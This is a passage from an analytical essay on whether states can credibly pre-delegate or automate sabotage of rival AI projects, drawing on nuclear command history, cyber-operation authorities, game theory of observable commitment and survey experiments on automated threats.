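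Feaver also distinguished two ways that states handle the problem. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the decision, and often the physical means to carry it out, for as long as possible. Under delegative control, commanders are given both early. Narang (2020) suggests that some nuclear powers may switch between the two as a crisis develops, because they need their weapons to be usable in the worst case.

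Pre-delegation depends on custody of the weapons as much as on written authority. In 1948 President Truman refused to hand nuclear weapons to the Pentagon, so an officer with permission to use one would not have had access to it. As Burr (2025) recounts, Eisenhower later moved most of the stockpile from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the Defense Department. That transfer made pre-delegation practical, but it left little except discipline to stop an officer from acting outside his instructions.

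Permissive action links were meant to fill that gap. These are locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming or detonating a weapon. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered them for weapons assigned to NATO, under a memorandum listed in President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. By March 1963, the project had the highest national priority. The locks let the president station weapons near the front without giving the troops there the ability to use them.

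But pre-delegation is meant for cases when nobody in Washington can send the code, so a lock whose code stays in Washington defeats it. The commander must already have everything he needs to give a valid order. Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander could make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone below him. If he holds the code, a lock can still keep his crews from launching without him, but it cannot stop him from ordering a launch himself. The American navy kept these locks off its submarine missiles through the Cold War, partly because a submarine might be out of contact when the order came.

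In a cyberattack on an AI project, hidden access to the rival's network would be the equivalent of the code. If an intelligence agency planted malicious software in a data centre but kept the means of activating it in the capital, an officer with authority to attack could not do so until somebody there released it. This would guard against a rash attack, but leaders afraid of retaliation could prevent the response by not releasing the means of activation, so the rival would have little more reason to fear the delegated response than an ordinary threat.

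Giving commanders the means early carries its own risk. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses an established red line. He attributes this to the steps a state must take to keep its forces always ready for use.

### The Cuban missile crisis

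During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, both superpowers had forces at sea or abroad whose commanders might have had to decide alone whether to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's instructions to American commanders were still in effect. General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, also had prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. No American commander used this authority, but the Air Force test-fired a long-range missile at the height of the crisis. The National Security Archive suggests that the experience may have helped turn McNamara against pre-delegation.

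The Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, had short-range Luna rockets and nuclear warheads for them. American analysts spotted the rockets on 25 October, but US policymakers learned only in 1992 that the warheads had been there too, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. If Kennedy had ordered an invasion, American troops could have faced nuclear weapons that their leaders did not know about.

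Historians disagree about whether Pliyev ever had the authority to use them. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said that Khrushchev had told Pliyev in person that he could use the Lunas against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. An order drafted in September 1962 would have given him this permission in writing, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. Some historians take the missing signature as a sign that Moscow had kept the decision for itself, while others think the spoken permission stood. On 22 October, however, Moscow told Pliyev to prepare to repel an attack without his nuclear weapons, and on 27 October it expressly forbade him to use them without its approval. If Gribkov was right, the Soviet leaders withdrew the authority just as the invasion it was meant for became likely.

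The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two of Pliyev's subordinates, Generals Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, gave the order after failing to reach him. Accounts differ on how far their standing orders allowed this, since the aircraft was taking photographs and had not attacked anyone. Malinovsky later told them they had been hasty. By acting before Pliyev or Moscow had decided, they raised the risk of war while their government was trying to negotiate an end to the crisis.

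During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if Soviet or Cuban forces shot down a U-2, American aircraft would attack the missile site responsible. When a U-2 was shot down days later, Kennedy held the attack back, and the next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Giving a commander firm authority to carry out the strike would have made the threat more credible, but the commander would probably have bombed Soviet troops a few hours before the crisis ended.

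The third episode of 27 October involved the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make it surface, while its crew were exhausted and out of contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war might have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. In Orlov's account, a more senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Other veterans doubt that Savitsky gave the order, and Arkhipov's own recollection puts the most dangerous moment after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft fired close by. The submarine captains also remembered their instructions differently, so it is uncertain whether they could use a nuclear torpedo without permission from Moscow.

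### Whether a commander would act when a leader would not

Some evidence suggests that officers are readier than presidents to use nuclear weapons. Declassified Air Force papers reported by *The New York Sun* show that Eisenhower overruled some of his commanders in the summer of 1958 and forbade nuclear strikes on China as a response to any communist blockade of the Taiwan Strait. According to War on the Rocks, Johnson shut down military planning ten years later for the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam, which had gone ahead without his full knowledge. A study of successive administrations, reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025), found that presidents issued nuclear threats but tried to avoid carrying them out.

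There are good reasons for such a difference. A president must decide whether an attack is worth the risk of war, while an officer with delegated authority only has to check whether the stated conditions hold. The officer has also rehearsed the procedure and expects to be punished for disobeying. Feaver and Geers add that officers may want to use their weapons to protect their forces, or because they fear losing the weapons, while civilians may accept such losses to keep a conflict from growing.

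In the Taiwan and Vietnam cases, however, the officers were proposing or planning to use nuclear weapons, knowing that a president would have the final say. That is much easier than giving the order alone. No American commander has had to decide whether to use his delegated nuclear authority, so nobody knows how many would have used it.

An officer told to attack an AI project would have particular reasons to hesitate. He would be striking first, relying on an intelligence report about computer work in a foreign building. He might also doubt that attacking a commercial data centre in peacetime was legal, and military training teaches officers to refuse unlawful orders. He would naturally telephone the capital before acting.

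If the officer can telephone, pre-delegation adds little. Suppose the rival thinks that a hesitant leader would order the attack with probability 0.4, and that a commander on his own would attack with probability 0.9. If the commander must ask the leader whenever he can reach him, and can do so 95 per cent of the time, the overall chance of an attack is

0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.425.

In the earlier example, with a 0.9 chance of detection and an attack sure to work, the threat needed at least a 0.67 chance of being carried out. To reach that figure, the commander would have to be out of contact more than half the time, which is plausible only if the capital has been destroyed.

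The state could drop the duty to consult, so that the commander attacks unless the leader stops him. This does not necessarily help. If every leader who would have refused to order the attack also stops it in time, it goes ahead only when both favour it, and the chance falls to 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. If half of the unwilling leaders let it proceed to avoid being blamed for whatever the rival did next, the chance is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, which is still slightly too low. These numbers are illustrative, but under this arrangement the gain in credibility comes from leaders who fail to intervene. A rival who knew a particular president well might not expect him to stand by.

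A government could also choose a more determined commander, as Schelling suggested. The Strategic Air Command had one in General Curtis LeMay, who told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing their aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. Soviet leaders would have had little reason to doubt his willingness to retaliate. But he was describing striking first, which went well beyond the retaliation Eisenhower wanted to authorize. An officer like LeMay in charge of sabotage might attack a rival's AI project on the first alarming report, and a rival that expected this would have less reason to hold back.

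### Delegated authority for cyber operations

Cyberattacks on AI projects would probably fall under existing rules. A directive President Obama issued in 2012 required the president to approve any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The memorandum is classified, but the Pentagon's general counsel said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate well-defined authorities to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. The secretary can then have Cyber Command, the military headquarters for such operations, carry them out without asking the president each time.

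Press reports in 2018 said that the looser rules covered only operations below the level of a use of force, or of death, destruction or significant economic harm. The president still decided on anything more serious. That summer Congress also authorized proportionate action in foreign networks against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran if the country was conducting an active and continuing campaign of cyberattacks on the United States. Training a powerful AI model would not meet that condition. President Biden's administration revised NSPM-13 in 2022, reportedly to give the White House and the State Department more say while leaving the Pentagon most of its authority.

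American policy has moved further towards offensive operations in 2026. Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* described plans to re-examine NSPM-13 as part of a new cyber strategy, which the White House published on 6 March. Fattahi (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, calls the strategy a decisive turn towards the offensive, though it came while the administration was making deep cuts to the civilian agency that protects American networks. Any change to NSPM-13 would probably also be classified.

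A more public delegation followed on 12 August, when Trump signed the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It sets up a programme under which approved private companies may spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and carry out "cyber effects operations", which disrupt or destroy a target's systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump memo lets vetted US firms run offensive cyber operations abroad* (2026). Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, run the programme under delegated authority. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), says that the companies will act under government direction and that officials must still write rigorous procedures for reviewing each operation. The targets are criminals,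 so the programme gives nobody authority to act against a foreign state's AI laboratory, but it shows a president willing to let officials below cabinet rank oversee destructive operations abroad when he expects little risk of war.

The same caution about escalation would probably split authority over a campaign against an AI project between the secretary and the president. Under the limits reported in 2018, the secretary might be able to authorise Cyber Command to slow a training run or corrupt some data. Disabling a data centre worth billions of dollars would cause significant economic harm and invite retaliation, so it would need the president's approval. Delegation would therefore cover only the lowest steps of the escalation that MAIM proposes. The president would still have to approve the later steps, where the president's will to act is most in doubt.

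Even when Cyber Command's officers have delegated authority to attack, they can decide that an operation is unwise. Governments delegate cyber operations mainly to save time. Delegation would work as a commitment device only if the president ordered the attack in advance and could not easily withdraw the order.

Speed is also a weaker reason for delegating sabotage than for delegating defence. Feaver and Geers expect defenders to need advance authority, and often automatic tools, because malicious code can do its damage before anyone has time to consult. They think an aggressive counterattack may not need advance authority, because technicians take so long to prepare one. Attackers might need months or years to get into a well-defended AI developer's network, which leaves ample time to brief a president.

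In their analysis, the hardest problem for cyber pre-delegation is attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. A state that threatens an AI project has less trouble with this, because large data centres are hard to hide and their owners are usually known. But it has to establish what the computers inside are doing, and an officer with delegated authority would know no more about that than his president.

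Such an officer might also find that he no longer had a weapon. A nuclear warhead in a guarded store still works years after the president signed the instructions. Hidden access to a computer network can disappear overnight if the owner replaces a server or repairs the flaw that let the intruders in. The officer would still have his authority and clear orders, but he would need months to find another way in.

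## Making the rival know of the arrangement and believe it

A state that binds itself to attack a rival's AI project gains nothing from doing so unless the rival hears about it, just as Schelling's house buyer needs the seller to hear about his bet.

### Commitments kept secret

Suppose the state in the earlier example replaces its hesitant leader with a machine and tells nobody. The rival still puts the chance of a response at 0.40 and the chance of an attack at 0.36, so it goes ahead. The true chance of an attack is now 0.88, so the secret machine has more than doubled the chance of conflict without deterring the rival.

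Nuclear powers kept their arrangements secret for most of the time they mattered. Eisenhower let only a handful of commanders read his instructions, and the public saw the first documents in 1998. Johnson renewed the instructions in March 1964, and six months later he told an audience in Seattle that the final responsibility for nuclear decisions must rest with the president. A Soviet planner who believed him might have concluded that killing the president would prevent retaliation. During the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders did not know that the Soviet commander had short-range nuclear weapons, let alone whether he could use them. Perimeter, a Soviet system that could pass launch authority to a bunker crew, entered service in 1985. Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

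Governments had reasons for this secrecy. Dulles worried about how allies would react, and an enemy who knew which officers held the authority could have attacked them first. Pre-delegation and Perimeter were also useful even when secret, because they would have let a country retaliate after its leaders had died. Opponents may have suspected that such arrangements existed anyway. A secret order to sabotage an AI project might save time but would not deter anyone.

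### Orders that the rival cannot read

A rival may know that a state has put a commander in charge of sabotage without knowing what his orders are. Economists have studied a similar problem in companies that hire managers to compete on their behalf. Katz (1991) argues in *Game-Playing Agents* that an agent's contract cannot bind his employer when outsiders cannot see it. This holds provided everybody knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting an agent to do what his employer wants, and that agent and employer have the same preferences over income and effort.

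A tough contract helps the employer only by changing what the rival does, and a contract the rival cannot see does not change that. The employer may as well order the agent to respond to the rival's move in whatever way suits the employer best at that point. The rival can work this out and behaves as though it faced the employer himself. The game therefore has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with the agent as without him. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only his own.

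Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, accept the result but think it leaves out a common and important case, in which outsiders can see that somebody has hired an agent but cannot read the contract. They illustrate this with a bargaining game in which the first player can offer the second either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keep the rest. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A second player who bargains for himself will accept $1, so the first player offers him that.

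Suppose the second player can hire an agent under one of two contracts. A tough contract pays the agent only if he rejects the low offer or accepts the high one, while a weak contract pays him for accepting either. If the first player can read the contract and sees that it is tough, he makes the high offer. If he sees only that an agent has been hired, he has to guess which contract it is. The low offer earns him $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while the high offer earns him $1 either way, so he makes the low offer whenever he thinks the chance of a weak contract is above one in five. The game therefore has one kind of equilibrium in which hiring an agent gets the second player the high offer and another in which it gains him nothing.

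Koçkesen and Ok argue that the first player should expect the agent's contract to be tough, because nobody would pay an agent to accept an offer they could have accepted themselves for free. By the same argument, a rival that saw a state set up a special command for attacking AI projects could infer that the command's orders were firm, because otherwise the leaders would have kept the decision for themselves.

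That inference is weaker for states than for bargainers. Koçkesen and Ok assume that the employer has no other reason to delegate and that he cannot renegotiate the contract after the game begins. American presidents have delegated cyber operations mainly to save time, so a rival that learned of a new sabotage command could assume it was created for the same reason. A president can also change a commander's orders by telephone after a crisis begins.

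Katz points to another way hidden contracts might bind. His conditions usually do not hold in practice, and terms an employer includes for ordinary reasons, such as motivating the agent, may also commit the employer. Military discipline could work like this. Armies punish disobedience for reasons unrelated to AI deterrence, and foreign governments know it. A rival that had seen a commander's standing order would therefore have some reason to expect him to follow it, although discipline would make him just as likely to obey if the president cancelled it.

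A leader might also publish an order and then cancel it in private. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, study public contracts that the parties can always renegotiate in secret, and find that announcing a contract may still have some binding effect. Whether it does depends on how each agent's best action changes with the other's, and on whether the opponent's actions directly help or harm the employer. A public order to attack could therefore still have some credibility, but a rival would have to consider whether the leader had since changed it in private.

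### When the rival sees imperfectly

A rival may learn something about an automatic system from spies and intercepted messages, but these will sometimes be wrong. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even a slight error in what the second player sees can remove the whole advantage of committing first. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) uses a small game that helps show why. The players saw only neutral labels, but the payoffs also fit a state that can switch on an automatic response and a rival that then decides whether to start a forbidden project.

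| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| State switches the system on | State 4.80, rival 2.40 | State 1.60, rival 0.80 |
| State leaves the system off | State 6.40, rival 3.20 | State 3.20, rival 4.80 |

The state gains 1.60 by leaving the system off, whatever the rival does, and this amount could stand for the danger of running it. If the rival can see the system perfectly, the state switches it on anyway, because the rival then holds back and the state gets 4.80 instead of 3.20.

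Suppose the rival's intelligence is wrong one time in a hundred. A rival that was certain the system was on would treat a report that it was off as one of those rare mistakes, and would still hold back. The state could then leave the system off and collect 6.40. The rival can foresee this, so it cannot be certain that the system is on. If both sides have to make a definite choice, the only stable outcome is that the state leaves the system off and the rival goes ahead whatever its spies report.

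Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players choose partly at random. With mixed strategies, the game also has an equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In that equilibrium of Huck and Müller's game, with a 10 per cent error rate, the state switches the system on nine times out of ten. The rival always holds back if its spies report that the system is on, and goes ahead five times out of eight if they report that it is off, so the state gains nothing by leaving it off more often. The state's average payoff is 4.60, so it keeps seven-eighths of what it would gain from a perfectly visible commitment.

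The theoretical dispute continued because the game has another mixed equilibrium close to the outcome without commitment. Schlag and a co-author (2001) examined many models of how players learn or evolve, and found that almost all of them allow the equilibrium in which the first mover has no advantage. *The Fragility of Commitment* reaches a conclusion like Bagwell's when the second player can see perfectly but has to pay a small cost to look. A second player who is sure what he will find won't pay to look, and the first mover has no reason to commit if nobody is watching. In that model, commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational.

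Huck and Müller studied the question in an experiment with students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each version of the game had 20 first movers and 20 second movers, who played five rounds against changing opponents. With a 1 per cent error rate, 13 first movers committed themselves in the first round and 19 in the last. With a 10 per cent error rate, the number rose from 7 to 14. Huck and Müller read this as support for van Damme and Hurkens, at least among experienced players.

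But governments would not get five practice rounds. In the first round with a 10 per cent error rate, about two-thirds of the first movers didn't commit themselves, much as Bagwell would predict. Foreign intelligence on a secret military system could easily be wrong more than 10 per cent of the time. A state that wanted its commitment to work the first time would have to make it unusually easy to see.

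### North Korea's published commitment

North Korea has published its commitment. Article 3 of its 2022 law on nuclear policy covers an enemy attack that endangers the command system of its nuclear forces. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* gives the key words as "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The wording doesn't specify whether a machine would launch the missiles or officers would follow a standing order.

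In March 2026 the North Korean parliament also revised the constitution. The new Article 89 gives Kim Jong Un command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority over their use to the state's nuclear command organization. This is the first time North Korea has mentioned delegation, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). The institute suggests that Kim wants to discourage South Korea and the United States from trying to kill him, since South Korean war plans include precision strikes on the North's leadership. In *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, Bulin writes that the change was probably a response to the American capture of Venezuela's president and the killing of Iran's supreme leader earlier in the year.

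Under the law, a strike follows automatically once the stated event has occurred, whereas the constitution lets Kim choose whether to give the authority to people he has appointed. Some press reports confused the two. The News called the automatic clause a revision and quoted the historian Andrei Lankov, who thought it might have been policy before. The Institute for the Study of War summarizes Article 89 inconsistently, saying in one place that Kim "should" delegate the authority and in another that he "may". A foreign government that relied on such accounts could not easily tell whether it faced a fixed rule or an option that Kim might never use.

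Pyongyang was also slow to publish the new text. Its constitution had been offline since March 2024 (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). South Korea's unification ministry described the revised version in May 2026. North Korea released the full text only in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). For about six months, the outside world knew of the delegation clause mainly through South Korea, one of the governments Kim presumably wanted to deter.

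Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, warns Seoul and Washington not to dismiss the constitutional changes as symbolic. The Institute for the Study of War is less sure that Kim would delegate in practice, because he wants absolute control over his armed forces. No North Korean court would force him to follow his own constitution. The threat is still fairly believable, because it concerns a war in which Kim may be dead and his surviving officers would have little to lose. A published law ordering an attack on a foreign AI project would lack that advantage, because the country's leaders would still be alive and could suspend it.

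### Medvedev's allusion to the Dead Hand

In July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, then deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, argued online with Trump over the war in Ukraine. Trump had set Russia a deadline for a ceasefire, called its economy dead and told Medvedev to watch his words. On 31 July, Medvedev told Trump to remember his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. The next day, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev meant it. He did not say whether they carried nuclear missiles or only ran on nuclear power. The Kremlin's spokesman played the matter down, saying that American submarines were always on duty anyway.

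Medvedev's post lacked most of what a commitment needs. He did not claim that anyone had switched Perimeter on or name an act that would set it off. The system's known purpose was to retaliate for a nuclear attack, which had nothing to do with a ceasefire deadline. Trump answered with a threat involving submarines, which outsiders could not check either because navies hide their submarines' positions.

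An experiment suggests that such vagueness weakens a threat. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an early version of a study of automated nuclear threats, compared explicit threats with an ambiguous one that did not mention nuclear use. Participants found the explicit threats more credible and were more willing to give in to them, whether a machine or a leader would carry them out. Leaders often prefer vague threats because they are easier to abandon, but this also gives a rival less reason to believe them.

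### Checking software and orders

An explicit announcement could still be a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, explain why a rival might doubt that a state had automated its nuclear forces. Leaders dislike giving up control over the decision to use them. If automated threats work, a state can gain by pretending to have the system while avoiding the danger of running it. A state that does have the system could try to prove it by sharing the source code, but the rival might find a weakness in the code and use it to disable the system.

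Even complete source code would not be enough to convince the rival. The rival would need to know that the same program was running on the real system and that nobody had replaced it after the inspection. It would also have to rule out a hidden override, which the system's owner would have the most reason to conceal. An inspector would have great difficulty proving that no override exists anywhere in the software, the communications or the power supply. Secret orders raise the same problem, because a leader who shows a rival a signed order cannot prove that he never signed another one cancelling it.

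Schwartz and Horowitz suggest other ways to make the claim more believable. A state could test the system openly or tell the rival about it privately. Its leader could announce it in public, staking his reputation on it. A rival might also find the claim more plausible if the state was losing a war, or if its ruler was known to distrust his own generals. Human sources and intercepted messages might confirm it. Each of these is evidence that the system exists, but none shows that the leaders could not stop it. For example, a test would show that the system can attack, but not whether anyone would switch it off in a crisis.

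Schwartz and Horowitz stress that the rival does not have to be certain, and the earlier model gives an idea of how much belief is enough. Let *b* be the probability, in the rival's view, that the announced machine is real and that nobody will stop it. If so, the response follows with probability 0.98. If not, the hesitant leader decides, and the probability is 0.40. The rival's estimate is therefore

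*e* = 0.98*b* + 0.40(1 − *b*).

With a 0.9 chance of detection and an attack sure to work, deterrence requires an *e* of at least 0.67. The announcement succeeds if *b* is at least 0.46, so a rival that thought the claim slightly more likely than not to be a bluff would still hold back. If the attack has only an even chance of stopping the project, *e* must reach 0.95, and *b* must then be about 0.95 as well. A state with reliable weapons can therefore deter its rival while leaving it in some doubt, but one whose sabotage might fail has to prove its commitment almost completely, which is hardest to do for software.

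### Showing a cyberweapon without losing it

A state that tells a rival how it would use a cyberweapon to shut down a data centre risks losing the weapon, because the rival's engineers learn what to repair. By contrast, a nuclear power can parade its missiles or test one over the ocean without making them less dangerous.

This happened with EternalBlue, an exploit the US National Security Agency had built for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. After learning that somebody had stolen it, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. Hackers published the exploit a month later. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the patch. Disclosure therefore does not protect everyone at once, but an AI developer that had just received a threat from a foreign government would probably install the patch the same day.

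A threatening state could reveal less. It could show the rival a stolen training log to prove it had been inside the network, without explaining how it got in. The rival would then know it had an intruder and would start looking for it. The state could also demonstrate a similar weapon on a less important target, though this would use up that weapon and might not convince the rival that better-defended systems were equally vulnerable. Or it could claim to have several ways in, and the rival would again have to decide whether to believe it.

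In the model, disclosure raises *e*, the chance that the rival expects a response, but may lower *a*, the chance that the response works. If *a* falls from 1 to 0.5, the threshold for deterrence rises from 0.60 to 0.86, which could cancel most of what the state gained by being believed.

Missiles and drones do not have this weakness, since a rival cannot make a data centre immune to explosives. A state that wants to advertise its response therefore has a reason to choose physical attack, but this is one of the later steps in MAIM's escalation and carries a greater risk of war. The covert first steps, which a leader would be most willing to automate, are the hardest to show to a rival in advance.

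### How British voters and politicians judged an automated threat

Nobody has tested whether a government would believe an automatic threat against its AI projects. The closest evidence comes from three survey experiments that Schwartz and Horowitz published in January 2026. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine had formally ended in 2025, and Putin, still in power, publicly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

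In the first study, one group read that Putin would make the final decision. Another group read that Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon automatically if early-warning systems detected the NATO attack, and that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". Both groups were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second was told that the automated system was already on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, and said whether Britain should cross it with its allies.

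The sentences about who would make the final decision may have exaggerated the contrast, because a real system might include an override. Schwartz and Horowitz removed them from the second and third studies. The sample in the third study was too small to divide, so each Member of Parliament (MP) judged both versions of the threat, in random order.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
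| Respondents | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Over 12 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39 per cent in both versions |
| Willingness to back down | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Support for crossing the red line about 9 points lower with automation |
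| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed crossing the red line when a computer would decide, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin would. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it, which Schwartz and Horowitz attribute partly to Britain's treaty duty to defend Estonia and partly to a suspicion that Russia was bluffing. They had also expected automation to make people see Russia as a greater threat and want more military spending, but neither effect was significant. Respondents were already so alarmed by any nuclear threat that automation could add little.

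The result for accidents makes the first study harder to interpret. Backing down is attractive only if it makes an attack less likely. Automation added about 12 points to the perceived chance of a strike if NATO crossed the line, and about 13 points to the perceived chance of an accidental strike if it did not. Taken literally, these figures mean that obeying Putin reduced the perceived risk of a strike no more when a computer controlled the response than when a human did. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of an accident may itself have led people to give in. If so, respondents may have acted on a more general fear, rather than on a belief that the machine would reliably strike if NATO crossed the line and hold off if it did not.

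The MPs thought Russia equally likely to use nuclear weapons in both versions, but were less willing to cross the red line when a machine would respond. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with, and some may have backed away from the worst outcome even though they did not think it more likely. Or they may have expected voters to forgive them more readily for giving in to an unprecedented threat.

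Neither explanation depends on the automatic threat being more credible, which was the reason for binding the response. If unfamiliarity frightened the MPs, the effect could fade once such systems became common. MPs who had read that the system was on and would launch automatically still put the chance of a launch at only 39 per cent. They may have assumed that somebody would intervene, since their version no longer included the sentence that gave the computer the final decision. The sample was small, and seeing both versions side by side may have encouraged some MPs to give different answers.

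For AI projects, the most important limit is that Schwartz and Horowitz deliberately removed the problem of verification so they could compare strong versions of both threats. They suggest later research on uncertainty about whether a system is really on. A real government would have to find out for itself whether the system was on, and its intelligence agencies might disagree.

The threat was also nuclear, and it came from Russia, which had built a partly automated launch system before. Sabotage of a data centre would frighten people much less. The respondents were British MPs, who may not react as leaders in Beijing or Washington would. They were deciding whether to defend an ally, whereas a government racing for superintelligence might think its own survival was at stake, and Schwartz and Horowitz expect threats to work less well as the stakes rise for the target. The MPs also had no way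 to weaken the Russian system, while a government that learned of an automatic cyberattack on its laboratories could order its engineers to look for the intruder and move the project elsewhere.

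## Choosing what sets off the response

Whoever sets up a pre-delegated or automatic response must choose a trigger, the observable event that sets it off. A president can weigh intelligence reports and allies' warnings together and conclude that a rival has gone too far, without having defined "too far" beforehand. But an officer under a standing order needs a written condition, and a machine needs one it can test against its data. The trigger can differ from the red line. Suppose a state forbids an intelligence recursion but programs its machine to react to a data centre's electricity use. The rival could then start a recursion without setting off the machine, or set it off by serving more customers.

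The designers of Perimeter had an easier task, because sensors can detect the physical effects of a nuclear explosion within moments. Progress in AI has no such effects. From the outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering the public's questions.

MIRI gives three tests for a red line: a rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing it, the state that sets the line can monitor it, and it can be communicated clearly. Every candidate red line for AI fails at least one of these tests, though a nuclear attack passes all three.

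### What a foreign government can see

Governments can most easily count chips, data centres and compute (processing power). Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that these are unreliable guides to a rival's progress. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model needed much less money and hardware than leading American models, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, and a trigger based on hardware would have missed it too.

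Arnold wants intelligence agencies to track new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data, along with talent and energy. An analyst could use all of this, but it is hard to turn into a condition that an officer or a machine could check. Hardware can also cause false alarms. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service and Washington mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. He mentions that American sabotage plans might by then have activated automatically, but does not pursue the idea.

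Arnold expects a rival state that feared sabotage to spread false information to make itself seem further behind. Even a state that was obeying the rules would have good reason to keep foreign spies out, because a spy who can monitor a laboratory's progress can also steal its methods.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a state would be threatening to respond to something it cannot see until the threat has worked. The state could avoid this problem by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be a threat of punishment. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say the stability of the whole scheme depends on high visibility into AI projects. They think visibility is probably high while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but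 warn that this could change.

### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | Who would observe it | How late it comes | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | The developer's staff, spies and whistleblowers | At the last stage | Keep people nominally in charge |
| Capability score | The developer and any testers it lets in | After the model exists | Hide the model, or improve it after the test |
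| Compute cluster above a set size | Intelligence agencies using satellites, power data and sales records | Before training starts | Use many small sites or better algorithms |
| Chip production | Monitors at a few factories and customs officials | Potentially years ahead | Use chips that already exist |
| Expulsion of inspectors | The inspectors and their governments | Depends on what the rival has already built | Obstruct inspectors without expelling them, or build elsewhere |

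### Measuring automated research

An intelligence recursion is the trigger closest to what MAIM forbids, but it may have no identifiable starting date. The best public evidence is an index published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

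Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work, the share rated AL4, in February and 26 per cent in August. That month, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The share that counted towards a threshold could therefore be over 90, 26 or zero per cent, depending on the level named in the order. The AL4 share rose by about four percentage points a month on average, so a five-point disagreement over how to rate the work would change the date the share crossed a threshold by more than a month.

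In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. A spy looking for the fleet of thousands that Hendrycks described would have reported that it already existed. To know whether a recursion had begun, the spy would have had to find out how closely people were supervising the agents.

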